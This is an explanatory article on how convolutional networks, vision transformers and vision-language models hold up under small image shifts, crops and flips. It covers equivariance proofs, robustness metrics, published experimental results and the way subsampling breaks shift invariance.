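# Shift, crop and flip robustness of image classifiers, and the inductive biases of convolutional networks

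## Why convolution seems to guarantee shift invariance

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "otter" or "Tibetan terrier". Convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, are a family of classifiers designed around the idea that an object's identity does not depend on its position in the picture. A CNN applies the same small detectors at every position, so moving the object should move the detections and change nothing else.

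In practice, a CNN's answer often depends on position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested several widely used CNNs on photographs shifted by a single pixel, a change that people cannot see. In some tests, the chance that the network's top answer would change approached 30%. The networks' developers had also trained them on randomly placed crops, which should have taught them to ignore position even if their architecture did not ensure this. The belief that CNNs ignore position rests on a correct theorem, but the theorem applies to a kind of network that almost nobody uses.

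### The parts of a convolutional network

A colour image 224 pixels on a side is a 224 × 224 grid with three numbers at each point. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights, often 3 × 3 or 5 × 5. To convolve the image with the filter, the computer lays the filter over one patch, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation, until the filter has covered the whole image. The totals, laid out by position, form a feature map. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large values wherever the picture goes from bright to dark from left to right, so its feature map marks those edges.

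The network next applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the map separately. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. The next layer's filters run over those maps, so later maps can respond to combinations of edges and eventually to parts of objects.

Most CNNs also shrink their feature maps. Pooling replaces each small neighbourhood with its maximum or average. The stride is the step by which a filter or pooling window moves. Stride 1 visits every position, while stride 2 visits every second position in each direction and so keeps a quarter of the values. One layer usually does both pooling and striding, but Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, pointed out that max pooling with stride 2 is two operations, taking the maximum in a window at every position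 and then discarding three quarters of the results.

The network turns its last feature maps into class scores. Older designs flatten the maps into one list and pass it to a fully connected layer, in which every output has a separate weight for every entry. Designs such as ResNet instead use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average over all positions, so the final layer receives one number per filter and no coordinates.

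### Equivariance, invariance and inductive bias

Two properties are easy to run together here. Write τ for the operation that shifts an image by some number of pixels. A function f is equivariant to shifts if, for every image x and every shift,

f(τx) = τf(x),

so that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. It is invariant to shifts if

f(τx) = f(x),

so that shifting the input leaves the output alone. A map of detected edges should be equivariant, because the edges travel with the object. The label "otter" should be invariant. An invariant classifier can therefore consist of equivariant layers followed by a single step that discards position.

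Equivariance is an example of an inductive bias, meaning whatever an architecture or training method favours independently of the data. Convolution builds in two assumptions. The first, locality, is that useful features are small, so a unit needs to read only a small patch. The second, weight sharing, is that a detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, so all positions can use the same weights.

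The saving in parameters is large. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network whose first feature maps each have 576 units, reading from a 28 × 28 input. If every unit had its own weight for every pixel, plus one constant term, a single map would need 452,160 parameters. Restricting each unit to a 5 × 5 patch reduces that to 14,976, and sharing weights across the units reduces it to 26. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise correctly.

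### The neocognitron and its successors

The design is older than that network. Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had already built a model called the cognitron, which treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns. The optical character readers of the time had a similar weakness, and most needed a preliminary step to put each character in a standard position. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, proposed a remedy modelled on the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual cortex.

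The neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells" with layers of "C-cells". S-cells are arranged in planes, now called feature maps. All the cells in a plane have the same pattern of input connections, each centred on a different place, so when a pattern in the input moves, a different S-cell in the same plane responds. Each C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small area does, so a slight movement of the input pattern does not change the C-cell's response. Each further stage tolerates a little more movement, until a single C-cell per plane covers the whole input. Fukushima wrote that the response of this last layer "is not affected by the pattern's position at all".

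His evidence was a computer simulation with a 16 × 16 input. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, at randomly shifted positions, and afterwards each digit triggered its own output cell wherever it appeared. In a second run, the network separated the letters X, Y, T and Z. It also worked with all ten digits, but only after careful tuning of its parameters. These results are good evidence that the mechanism can work on a handful of small characters, but they do not establish that it must work on any pattern. The planes also become sparser with depth, from 16 × 16 cells in the first layer to one in the last, which would later cause problems.

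Le Cun and colleagues kept the alternating structure, which they called "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", but replaced Fukushima's unsupervised learning with backpropagation, which adjusts every weight according to the error at the output. They trained the network on digits from handwritten US postal codes, along with some printed ones, and it misclassified 3.4% of the test set. They claimed less about position than Fukushima had. They observed that shifting the input shifts the feature map and otherwise leaves it unchanged, which gives "a certain level of shift invariance". They credited further tolerance to the layers that average and subsample, reasoning that higher-level features need less precise locations. Their experiment was a weak test of both claims, since they had already rescaled every digit to fit a 16 × 16 frame.

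### A proof for networks without subsampling

For one class of network the strong claim holds exactly. Take a one-dimensional image, a row of numbers x(n), and join its ends into a ring so that no position is an edge. A filter with weights w(k) gives the response

r(n) = Σₖ w(k) x(n + k).

Now shift the image by Δ places, so that the value at position n is x(n − Δ). The new response at n is

Σₖ w(k) x(n + k − Δ) = r(n − Δ),

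which is the old response, shifted by Δ. Convolution is therefore equivariant. The step depends on weight sharing: if the weights varied with the position n, the shifted image would meet different weights and the equality would fail.

ReLU acts on each number separately, and pooling with stride 1 applies the same rule at every position, so both are equivariant too. Stacking equivariant layers preserves the property, because f₂(f₁(τx)) = f₂(τf₁(x)) = τf₂(f₁(x)). The same argument covers several channels and two dimensions. At the end comes global pooling, which adds up each final map:

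Σₙ r(n − Δ) = Σₙ r(n).

Both sides add the same numbers in a different order, so the pooled values and everything the network computes from them, including the class scores, stay the same. The proof holds for any weights and any image, so the guarantee applies both before and after training.

In the example below, the signal is a row of eight values that wraps around at the ends, and the filter subtracts each value from the one to its right.

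| Step | Original | Shifted one place to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 2 5 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 5 1 0 0 0 |
| Filter response | 2 3 −4 −1 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 3 −4 −1 0 0 0 |
| After ReLU | 2 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 3 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Global average | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The last step does not need full equivariance. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) use a weaker condition called sum-shift-invariance, which requires the sum over each final feature map to stay the same when the input shifts, even if the individual values change. Any method that restores this property makes the classifier invariant, whatever it does to the maps inside the network.

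Azulay and Weiss also tested the theorem by training two small CNNs, one with subsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.8, but only the network without subsampling was perfectly invariant. It stayed so even on images shrunk to sizes absent from its training and set in a black frame. But avoiding subsampling requires much more computation. Removing a stride-2 layer quadruples the number of positions in every layer after it, so removing five leaves the last layers with 1,024 times as many positions to compute. Azulay and Weiss judged the approach infeasible for larger images.

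### Full and partial invariance

The black-frame test matters because a network can also learn to ignore position by training on many shifted copies of its images. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. Their example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records how much fine and coarse detail the image contains but not where the detail lies. A partially invariant system gives the same output only if the pattern, or something similar, appeared in the training set. Their example is a support vector machine trained on shifted copies. This older type of classifier draws its boundary using selected training examples.

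The stride-1 network is fully shift invariant by construction. The widely used CNNs that Azulay and Weiss examined were not fully invariant, and their invariance was strongest on photographs that resembled their training images. Because the two kinds of network can behave identically on familiar images, a test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot distinguish them.

### Three ways to shift an image

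Shifting a finite image to the right leaves an empty strip on its left that must be filled. The choice of fill affects both what can be proved and what experiments measure.

A circular shift fills the empty strip with the pixels pushed off the opposite side. For an image of height H and width W, Zhang writes the shifted pixel at row h and column w as the original pixel at row (h − Δh) mod H and column (w − Δw) mod W. No information is lost, and if the convolutions also wrap around, the computation matches the ring in the proof exactly. Any remaining sensitivity must then come from the network, not from the edges of the picture. In most photographs, however, the shift creates an unnatural seam. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) notes that circular shifts can be realistic for an object on a uniform background, such as a retina in a medical scan, or for a horizontal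 turn of a panoramic 360° camera.

A crop shift moves the window that selects which part of a larger image the network receives. The usual test procedure for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, takes the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, which leaves room to slide the window by up to 16 pixels in each direction. Sliding it removes some pixels and adds others, similar to what happens when a camera moves. No architecture can guarantee invariance to every crop shift, because the object may leave the frame.

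Both of these move the image by whole pixels, whereas a real camera moves continuously. A fractional shift moves the image by part of a pixel, so the computer has to construct values between the stored ones. Michaeli and colleagues compute them from the only smooth signal that passes through all the stored values and contains no detail finer than the pixel grid can represent. To shift the image by half a pixel, they move that signal by half a pixel and read it off again at the grid points. In their experiments, one network that was almost perfectly stable under whole-pixel circular shifts was only slightly more stable than an ordinary CNN under half-pixel shifts.

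### What the proof assumes and real networks break

The most important assumption is stride 1. If the network keeps only every second response after ReLU, starting with the first, the average is 0.5 for the original signal in the table and 0.75 for the shifted copy. A shift of two places restores 0.5, because the responses again land on positions that the network keeps. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the general rule that networks with circular padding and global pooling are invariant to shifts that are multiples of the product of all the strides. A network with five stride-2 layers is therefore guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Le Cun and colleagues added subsampling partly for tolerance to movement, but it removes the exact guarantee of invariance to every shift.

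Real images also have edges, and most CNNs pad them with zeros instead of wrapping opposite edges around to meet each other. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that two overlapping crops differ slightly near their borders and that each layer spreads the difference further inward, so a network can lose its invariance even without subsampling.

Some networks omit the global pooling step and instead apply a fully connected layer to the flattened feature map. This layer has a different weight for each position, which discards the equivariance of the earlier layers. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) regard this as the main structural weakness of such designs in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. When they put global average pooling into VGG-16, an older network with fully connected layers at the end, its average relative loss under shifts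 fell from 0.09 to 0.05. A periodic sensitivity to shifts remained, which they traced to the pooling layers' stride.

The last assumption is that Δ is a whole number. Even a stride-1 network on a ring with global pooling is not guaranteed to be invariant to a half-pixel shift. Convolution commutes with fractional shifts, but applying ReLU to the stored values is not the same as applying it to the smooth signal they were sampled from.

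## How shift robustness is measured, and how models compare

A stride-1 network on a ring needs no test because the proof covers every image and every whole-pixel shift. For other classifiers, invariance is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it by shifting images and recording how the output changes. They use several measures, which can give very different results. For single-pixel shifts, DINOv2, a widely used image model from Meta, scores 97.6% on one measure and 62.4% on another.

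### Counting changed answers

f(x) is the label that a classifier ranks first for image x, and T(x, Δ) is the same image shifted by Δ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so its average over many images is the share for which the statement is true.

Azulay and Weiss apply one fixed change of a single pixel to every image and report the probability that the top label changes:

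P(top-1 change) = average over x of 1[f(T(x, Δ)) ≠ f(x)].

This counts every change of label equally. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a shift swaps them, the swap weighs as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.05. Azulay and Weiss therefore also report the mean absolute change. For each image they take the class c that ranked first before the shift and record how far its probability p moves:

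mean absolute change = average over x of |p(c, T(x, Δ)) − p(c, x)|.

Here the near-tie contributes 0.02 and the collapse 0.90. A drop from 0.95 to 0.55 contributes 0.40 even if the label survives it.

Consistency allows the shift to vary. It is the share of random shifts that leave the label as it was:

consistency = average over x and Δ of 1[f(T(x, Δ)) = f(x)].

With a single fixed shift, consistency is 1 minus the probability of a top-1 change. Zhang instead compares two random shifts of the same image with each other, not with the unshifted original, which gives a different number. Suppose an image's label changes from "otter" to "weasel" under three of eight possible shifts. Five of the eight shifts agree with the original, or 62.5%, while two shifts drawn at random agree with each other with probability (5/8)² + (3/8)², or about 53%.

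Worst-case shift robustness is the share of images whose label no shift in a given set can change:

worst-case robustness = average over x of the minimum over Δ of 1[f(T(x, Δ)) = f(x)].

The minimum is 1 only if every shift in the set leaves the label unchanged. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) call this quantity adversarial robustness because it corresponds to an opponent who can try every shift and choose the most damaging one.

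A small example separates the two. Take four images and the eight possible one-pixel shifts (left, right, up, down and the four diagonals). Suppose the label changes under 0, 1, 0 and 3 of the shifts respectively. Four of the 32 trials changed the answer, so consistency is 28/32, or 87.5%. But only two of the four images came through all eight shifts, so worst-case robustness is 50%. If all four changes had fallen on one image, worst-case robustness would have been 75%, and if each image had suffered one, it would have been zero. Consistency would have been 87.5% every time. In general, for a set of N shifts,

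1 − N × (1 − consistency) ≤ worst-case robustness ≤ consistency,

and the position within that range depends on whether the failures cluster on a few fragile images.

Michaeli and colleagues report a stricter measure, adversarial accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every shift in a set. An image that gets the same wrong label under every shift counts as a failure here but as a success for worst-case robustness. Worst-case scores depend on the set of shifts, so the set should be stated with the score. In their tests, an ordinary ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, correctly classifies 82.1% of unshifted ImageNet images. Its adversarial accuracy is 76.6% for whole-pixel circular shifts of 1 to 31 pixels in each direction, 73.7% for half-pixel steps over about the same range, and 77.8% for much finer fractional shifts of at most one pixel.

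### Flip rates, nearest neighbours and derivatives

Video suggests another way of counting, because what a viewer notices is a label that flickers from frame to frame. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a dataset called ImageNet-P for this purpose. It turns each ImageNet validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence applying one kind of gentle change. In the translation sequence the picture slides from right to left one pixel at a time. For m sequences of n frames, the flip probability is

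FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)],

where i runs over sequences and j over frames 2 to n. Dividing by the flip probability of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, gives the flip rate, and averaging over all ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

Flip probability compares each frame with the one before it, so it can differ greatly from consistency. If the label in a 31-frame sequence switches once, at frame 17, and stays switched, that is one flip in 30 steps, or 3.3%. If the label alternates at every frame, the flip probability is 100%. In both sequences, half of the later frames disagree with the first. Zhang reports that a standard ResNet-50 flips 7.9% of the time and has a mean flip rate of 58.0, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Both figures are averages over ten kinds of change, of which shifts are only one; the others include noise, blur, snow, brightness and rotation.

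All of these measures use only the final label. Many current systems use an image network as an encoder, meaning that another program takes its feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as input. Shifman and Weiss wanted to test the vector itself, but it was difficult to decide how large a difference in 1,000 numbers should count as a change. They instead search the roughly 1,300 other images of the same class as each test image for the one with the most similar vector, then repeat the search with the shifted image. The representation counts as stable if both searches return the same image. Formally, they replace f(x) in the formulas for consistency and worst-case robustness with the index of the nearest neighbour. An encoder whose vector never changes must also give stable labels, but stable labels on one task do not guarantee a stable vector.

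Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, do without a list of shifts altogether and measure how fast the output starts to change as the image starts to move. Let F(x) be the network's full vector of outputs and v a direction. For a network that should be invariant, the Lie derivative along v is

LF(x) = limit, as t goes to 0, of [F(T(x, tv)) − F(x)] / t.

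If the output is a feature map, it ought to move with the image, so they shift it back by tv before subtracting. A perfectly equivariant layer then scores zero as well. To get one number per model they average the squared length of this vector and divide by its number of entries, which gives the local equivariance error:

LEE = average over x of ‖LF(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so the error of a whole network splits into one contribution per layer, each multiplied by how much the later layers amplify or damp it. This helps diagnose which layers cause the error. A test with whole-pixel shifts always gives a ReLU layer zero error, whereas the Lie derivative also measures the error ReLU makes under fractional shifts. However, it measures the effect of infinitesimal shifts, so a small average value does not rule out a changed label after a shift of several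 pixels. Gruver and colleagues call it a proxy for the global property. They checked it against consistency under shifts of up to 10 pixels and found similar trends across models.

### The one-pixel experiment on early networks

Azulay and Weiss's figure of nearly 30% comes from testing six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. Three networks came from the Keras software library (VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121). InceptionResNetV2 expects a 299 × 299 input, and the others expect 224 × 224. Because photographs come in other sizes, there were four ways to make a one-pixel change.

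- **Crop.** Cut a random square from the photograph, resize it to the input size, then repeat with the square moved diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black border.** Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at a random position on a black canvas, then move it by one pixel.
- **Filled border.** Do the same, but fill the canvas with weighted averages of the nearest picture pixels.
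- **Rescaling.** Keep the small picture in place on its black canvas and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 × 100 to 101 × 101. This is a change of size and not a shift.

In all four cases, people cannot see the difference between the two images. The table covers the two protocols that Azulay and Weiss tabulate. It gives the share of images whose top label changed, with the mean absolute change in brackets.

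| Network | Source | Crop | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% (0.027) | 11% (0.03) |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% (0.038) | 18% (0.06) |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% (0.058) | 29% (0.093) |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% (0.04) | 20% (0.086) |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% (0.045) | 19% (0.079) |

The 30% figure is thus the top of a wide range. It comes from one copy of ResNet-50, tested on small pictures on black canvases, which its training had not included. Another copy, with different weights, changed its answer on 6.1% of images under the crop protocol. However, Azulay and Weiss applied the same change to every image, so these figures are closer to consistency than to the worst case. An adversary who could choose among shifts would have changed more answers. Near-ties between classes also do not explain all of the instability. With the black border, the mean absolute change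 in the Keras ResNet-50's probability for its first-choice class was more than nine percentage points.

The crop protocol is hard to compare with later work because the one-pixel shift happens before resizing. If the random square is 448 pixels wide, one pixel of the photograph becomes half a pixel of the network's input, so most of these "one-pixel" shifts were fractional in the input.

### Crop shifts on newer models

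Shifman and Weiss repeated the comparison on stronger models. They resized each image before moving the crop, so every shift was a whole number of pixels at the network's input. Some hope that enough training data will produce robustness, and two of the models represent that approach. OpenCLIP learned to match two billion images with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-L, a large ConvNeXt, are CNNs trained on ImageNet's labels. AFC is the alias-free convnet of Michaeli and colleagues, designed so that circular shifts cannot affect its output. The figures below are percentages for shifts of at most one pixel, with no robustness method added to any model.

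| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst case | Nearest neighbour, random shift | Nearest neighbour, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |

DINOv2's two scores from the start of this section, 97.6% and 62.4%, differ for two reasons. A random one-pixel shift leaves its label unchanged 97.6% of the time, but an adversary who can try all eight shifts can change the label on 6.5% of images, which lowers the score to 93.5%. If failures were independent, only about 82% of images would keep their label under all eight shifts, so the failures must cluster. An image that fails at all fails under about three of its eight shifts on average. The remaining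 drop, from 93.5% to 62.4%, comes from checking whether the nearest neighbour changes, rather than the label. The feature vector can move a good deal without changing the label, since a thousand classes divide up the space coarsely, but much smaller movements can change which of 1,300 pictures of the same class is closest.

According to the paper's abstract, a one-pixel translation can significantly change the representation "for approximately 40% of the test images" in state-of-the-art models. This figure is 100% minus the last column, which gives 37.6% for DINOv2 and 43.0% for OpenCLIP. It is the share of images for which at least one of eight shifts changes the nearest neighbour. For DINOv2, a typical one-pixel shift disturbs only 15.2% of images, and only 6.5% of labels change.

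A new nearest neighbour may not be a "significant" change. Among 1,300 photographs of Tibetan terriers, two may be almost equally close to the query, so a tiny movement of the vector could swap them. The test counts the swap without considering the distance. Near-ties cannot fully explain the changes, though, because AFC kept its neighbour under all eight shifts on 89.8% of images in the same kind of search. The measure seems better suited to comparing encoders than to stating how badly any one of them performs.

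ConvNeXt-L does about as well as DINOv2. It is slightly ahead in all four stability columns, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. With samples of about 1,000 images, a gap of 0.9 points in the worst-case label score amounts to about nine images, too few to rank the two models. The table does count against the idea that training on far more images is what makes a model stable under shifts, since ConvNeXt-L is a CNN trained on ImageNet alone.

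Larger shifts widen the gap between worst-case scores and consistency under random shifts. When Shifman and Weiss allowed shifts of up to nine pixels in each direction, 360 in all, DINOv2's worst-case score fell to 84.2% for labels and 26.9% for nearest neighbours. Its consistency under random shifts of that size was still 95.9%.

### Accuracy as a confound

A classifier that answers "otter" to every image has perfect consistency, so stability is worth little without accuracy. Among useful models, accurate ones tend to look more stable. If a model gives the right class a probability of 0.98, that probability must drop a lot before another class overtakes it, while a model that gives two terrier breeds similar probabilities may switch labels after a slight change to the image. Shifman and Weiss point out that accuracy contributes to robustness whenever the label is the output under test, and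 in their table the worst-case label scores of models without shift-proof designs run roughly in order of accuracy. OpenCLIP, for example, trails ResNet-50 on worst-case labels (85.4% to 86.5%) but leads it on nearest neighbours (57.0% to 46.3%). It also has the lowest accuracy in the table, though Shifman and Weiss measured that accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier and used a trained linear one for the other four models. Accuracy doesn't fully explain stability, since AFC is about as accurate as ResNet-50 but its labels are far more stable.

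Gruver and colleagues found the same association in a much larger set of models. They computed the Lie derivative for 410 pretrained classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers (which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence) and networks built from fully connected layers. The equivariance error for shifts fell steadily as test accuracy rose. At equal accuracy, this error did not differ significantly between CNNs and the other designs, although only CNNs have convolution's equivariance built in. The models also differ in size, training data and training recipe, so the correlation does not show whether stability helps accuracy, accuracy brings stability, or better training produces both.

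Reporting the accuracy on shifted images does not get around the problem, because gains and losses cancel. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, set out the bookkeeping for digital corruptions and photographs of screens and prints, and it carries over to shifts unchanged. Each image falls into one of five groups:

- right before and after (k);
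- right before, wrong after, a harmful flip (h);
- wrong before, right after, a correction (r);
- wrong both times with the same label (s);
- wrong both times with different labels (w).

A shift can make a correct label wrong (for a share h of images), make a wrong label correct (r), or replace one wrong label with another (w). Accuracy falls by h − r, while the share of changed labels is h + r + w. If h, r and w are 6%, 5% and 4%, accuracy falls by only one percentage point although 15% of labels change. Consistency counts all three kinds of change together, and adversarial accuracy ignores r and w. Reporting the three shares separately would show whether a stable model is stable on the images it classifies correctly.

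### Borders, cropping and interpolation

The score also depends on how the experimenter shifts the image. Shifting a crop can push the object out of the frame, in which case a changed prediction is not a failure of robustness. To avoid this, Shifman and Weiss chose test images whose labelled object lies inside every possible 224 × 224 crop of the resized image. Azulay and Weiss did not require this of their random square crops, and they acknowledged that cropping removes information that might matter for classification.

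Placing the whole picture on a black canvas keeps all the information but produces an image unlike most training photographs. In the table of early networks, the black border raised the rate of changed labels in every row, roughly doubling it in some and more than tripling it in others. To find the cause, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture. A one-pixel change altered about 10% of answers at sizes close to what the network expected, and about 30% at sizes near 100 pixels for the more modern networks. Much of the extra sensitivity therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar scale, not from the black pixels themselves.

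A 2022 workshop paper, which shares the main title *Lost in Translation* with Shifman and Weiss's paper, tested classifiers without either confound. It used outlines of the objects in ImageNet images to search for the most harmful shifts and rotations that kept the object fully in view and needed no black padding. Accuracy still dropped consistently across a large set of classifiers. This is a worst-case result for shifts and rotations combined, but it shows that classifiers can fail without cut-off objects or black borders.

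Circular shifts avoid both problems, but they leave out the new content that enters at the image's edges whenever a camera moves. Chaman and Dokmanić combined them with circular padding to keep borders out of the measurement, so the score isolates the effect of subsampling. They used random shifts of up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 32 on ImageNet. Under whole-pixel circular shifts, AFC's output, and so its nearest neighbour, stays the same for every image. Under one-pixel crop shifts, which differ from circular shifts only in the thin strip of pixels at the edge, at least one shift changes the nearest neighbour for one image in ten.

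For fractional shifts, results also depend on the interpolation method. Michaeli and colleagues use one that preserves detail, whereas Gruver and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels and so slightly blurs the image. Some of the change that Gruver and colleagues record may be a response to the blur. Even AFC, whose guarantee covers fractional circular shifts, is no longer perfectly invariant under bilinear interpolation.

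### Newer image encoders

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the tests to other transformers and to tasks beyond classification. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports results for its unmodified baseline, XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer with 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The model's prediction stayed the same under 83.7% of random whole-pixel circular shifts, and it classified 50.9% of images correctly under every shift in the test grid. Its consistency is far below the 94.5% that ResNet-50 reached in Shifman and Weiss's test, but the two tests used different shifts over different ranges, so these numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

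For segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from shifts. Its experiment rolls each image around its edges, extracts DINOv2's features, rolls the features back and feeds them to a linear classifier trained on unrolled images. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, went from 0.762 to 0.760. Turning the image upside down reduced it to 0.476, so the test can detect a loss of performance. The result is compatible with Shifman and Weiss's 62.4%, because an average over a whole dataset hides changes that cancel out, and a linear classifier can learn to ignore the parts of the feature vector that depend on position. *What DINO saw* gives the second explanation and adds that this protection may fail when the classifier has little training data.

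Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, measures the instability directly in the features, for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. He runs the model K = 4 times, with the patch grid starting at four different offsets, and realigns the results so that each location p has four feature vectors F₁(p) to F₄(p) with mean F̄(p). The phase variance is their average squared distance from that mean:

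σ²(p) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Fₖ(p) − F̄(p)‖².

On HPatches, a benchmark for matching points between images, the variance was 0.000140 for DINOv2 and 0.000082 for DINOv3. That looks like progress between generations, but variance depends on the scale of the features, which may differ between the two models. Task scores also suggest progress, but only tentatively. Averaging the outputs over the four grids improved matching accuracy by 3.75 points for DINOv2 and 0.96 for DINOv3, as one would expect if the newer model depended less on where the grid falls. On one of the segmentation tests, however, the two models gained almost the same amount, 0.87 and 0.88 points.

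### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, and most contain an image encoder of the kind discussed above. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tests whether such models keep their answers when the image is shifted slightly. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" when asked whether an image contains two monarch butterflies, but "no" after a circular shift of two pixels to the left.

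Their main test applies eight horizontal circular shifts, of 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels in each direction, to images with questions that have short fixed answers such as yes or no. They define stability through the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ, where pₐ is the share of an image's variants that receive answer a. Entropy is zero only if every variant gets the same answer, so the share of zero-entropy questions equals worst-case robustness. They also report the share of individual shifted copies whose answer changed, which is 1 minus consistency. The table gives both measures for the NaturalBench benchmark.

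| Model | Shifted copies with a changed answer | Questions with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

As with DINOv2, most shifts do no harm, and the harmful ones are concentrated in certain questions, where the answer changes under roughly three of the eight shifts. The larger commercial systems, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were no more consistent than the small open models, though Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only the first 560 images. All seven models have since had successors, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

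LLaVA-1.5 has the best scores in the table, but its test may have been easier because it shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels. A 4-pixel shift in an image 1,024 pixels wide reaches its encoder as a 1.3-pixel shift. Comparing these scores with those of image classifiers is even harder, because a yes-or-no question has one alternative answer, while ImageNet has 999. The shifts here are also larger than one pixel and leave a seam where opposite edges of the image meet.

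Sensitivity to shifts also depends on the kind of question. On SeedBench, a broader benchmark, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to 31% of questions about counting objects, 31% of questions about text in the image, and 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect if shifts mainly disturb small features, since counting and reading depend more on fine detail than recognizing a scene does.

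Accuracy is related to stability here as well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change in the study. These changes also included rotation, rescaling, padding and overlaid text. Stability under them had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer a question correctly, based only on which changes had altered the smaller open models' answers. At 92% precision, it identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while Gemini's own confidence scores identified 21%.

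## How subsampling breaks shift invariance

Much of the instability in these tests comes from the layers that shrink a CNN's feature maps. Zhang illustrates this by applying max pooling, with a window of two and a stride of two, to the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The windows contain (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. After the signal shifts by one place, every window contains one 0 and one 1, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Global average pooling would then give 0.5 for the original signal and 1 for the shifted one.

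Max pooling with stride 2 is a dense maximum followed by subsampling. The dense maximum replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour. Subsampling then keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. The table shows the two steps separately for a circular signal, where the last value's right-hand neighbour is the first value.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one | Shifted by two |
|---|---|---|---|
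| Signal | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Dense maximum | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 |
| After subsampling | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Global average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The dense maximum shifts with the signal, as the proof for stride-1 networks requires. Subsampling breaks this property because it keeps the same grid positions however the image shifts. With a stride of 2, a shift of one position moves the values at odd positions to even ones, so the layer keeps values it previously discarded.

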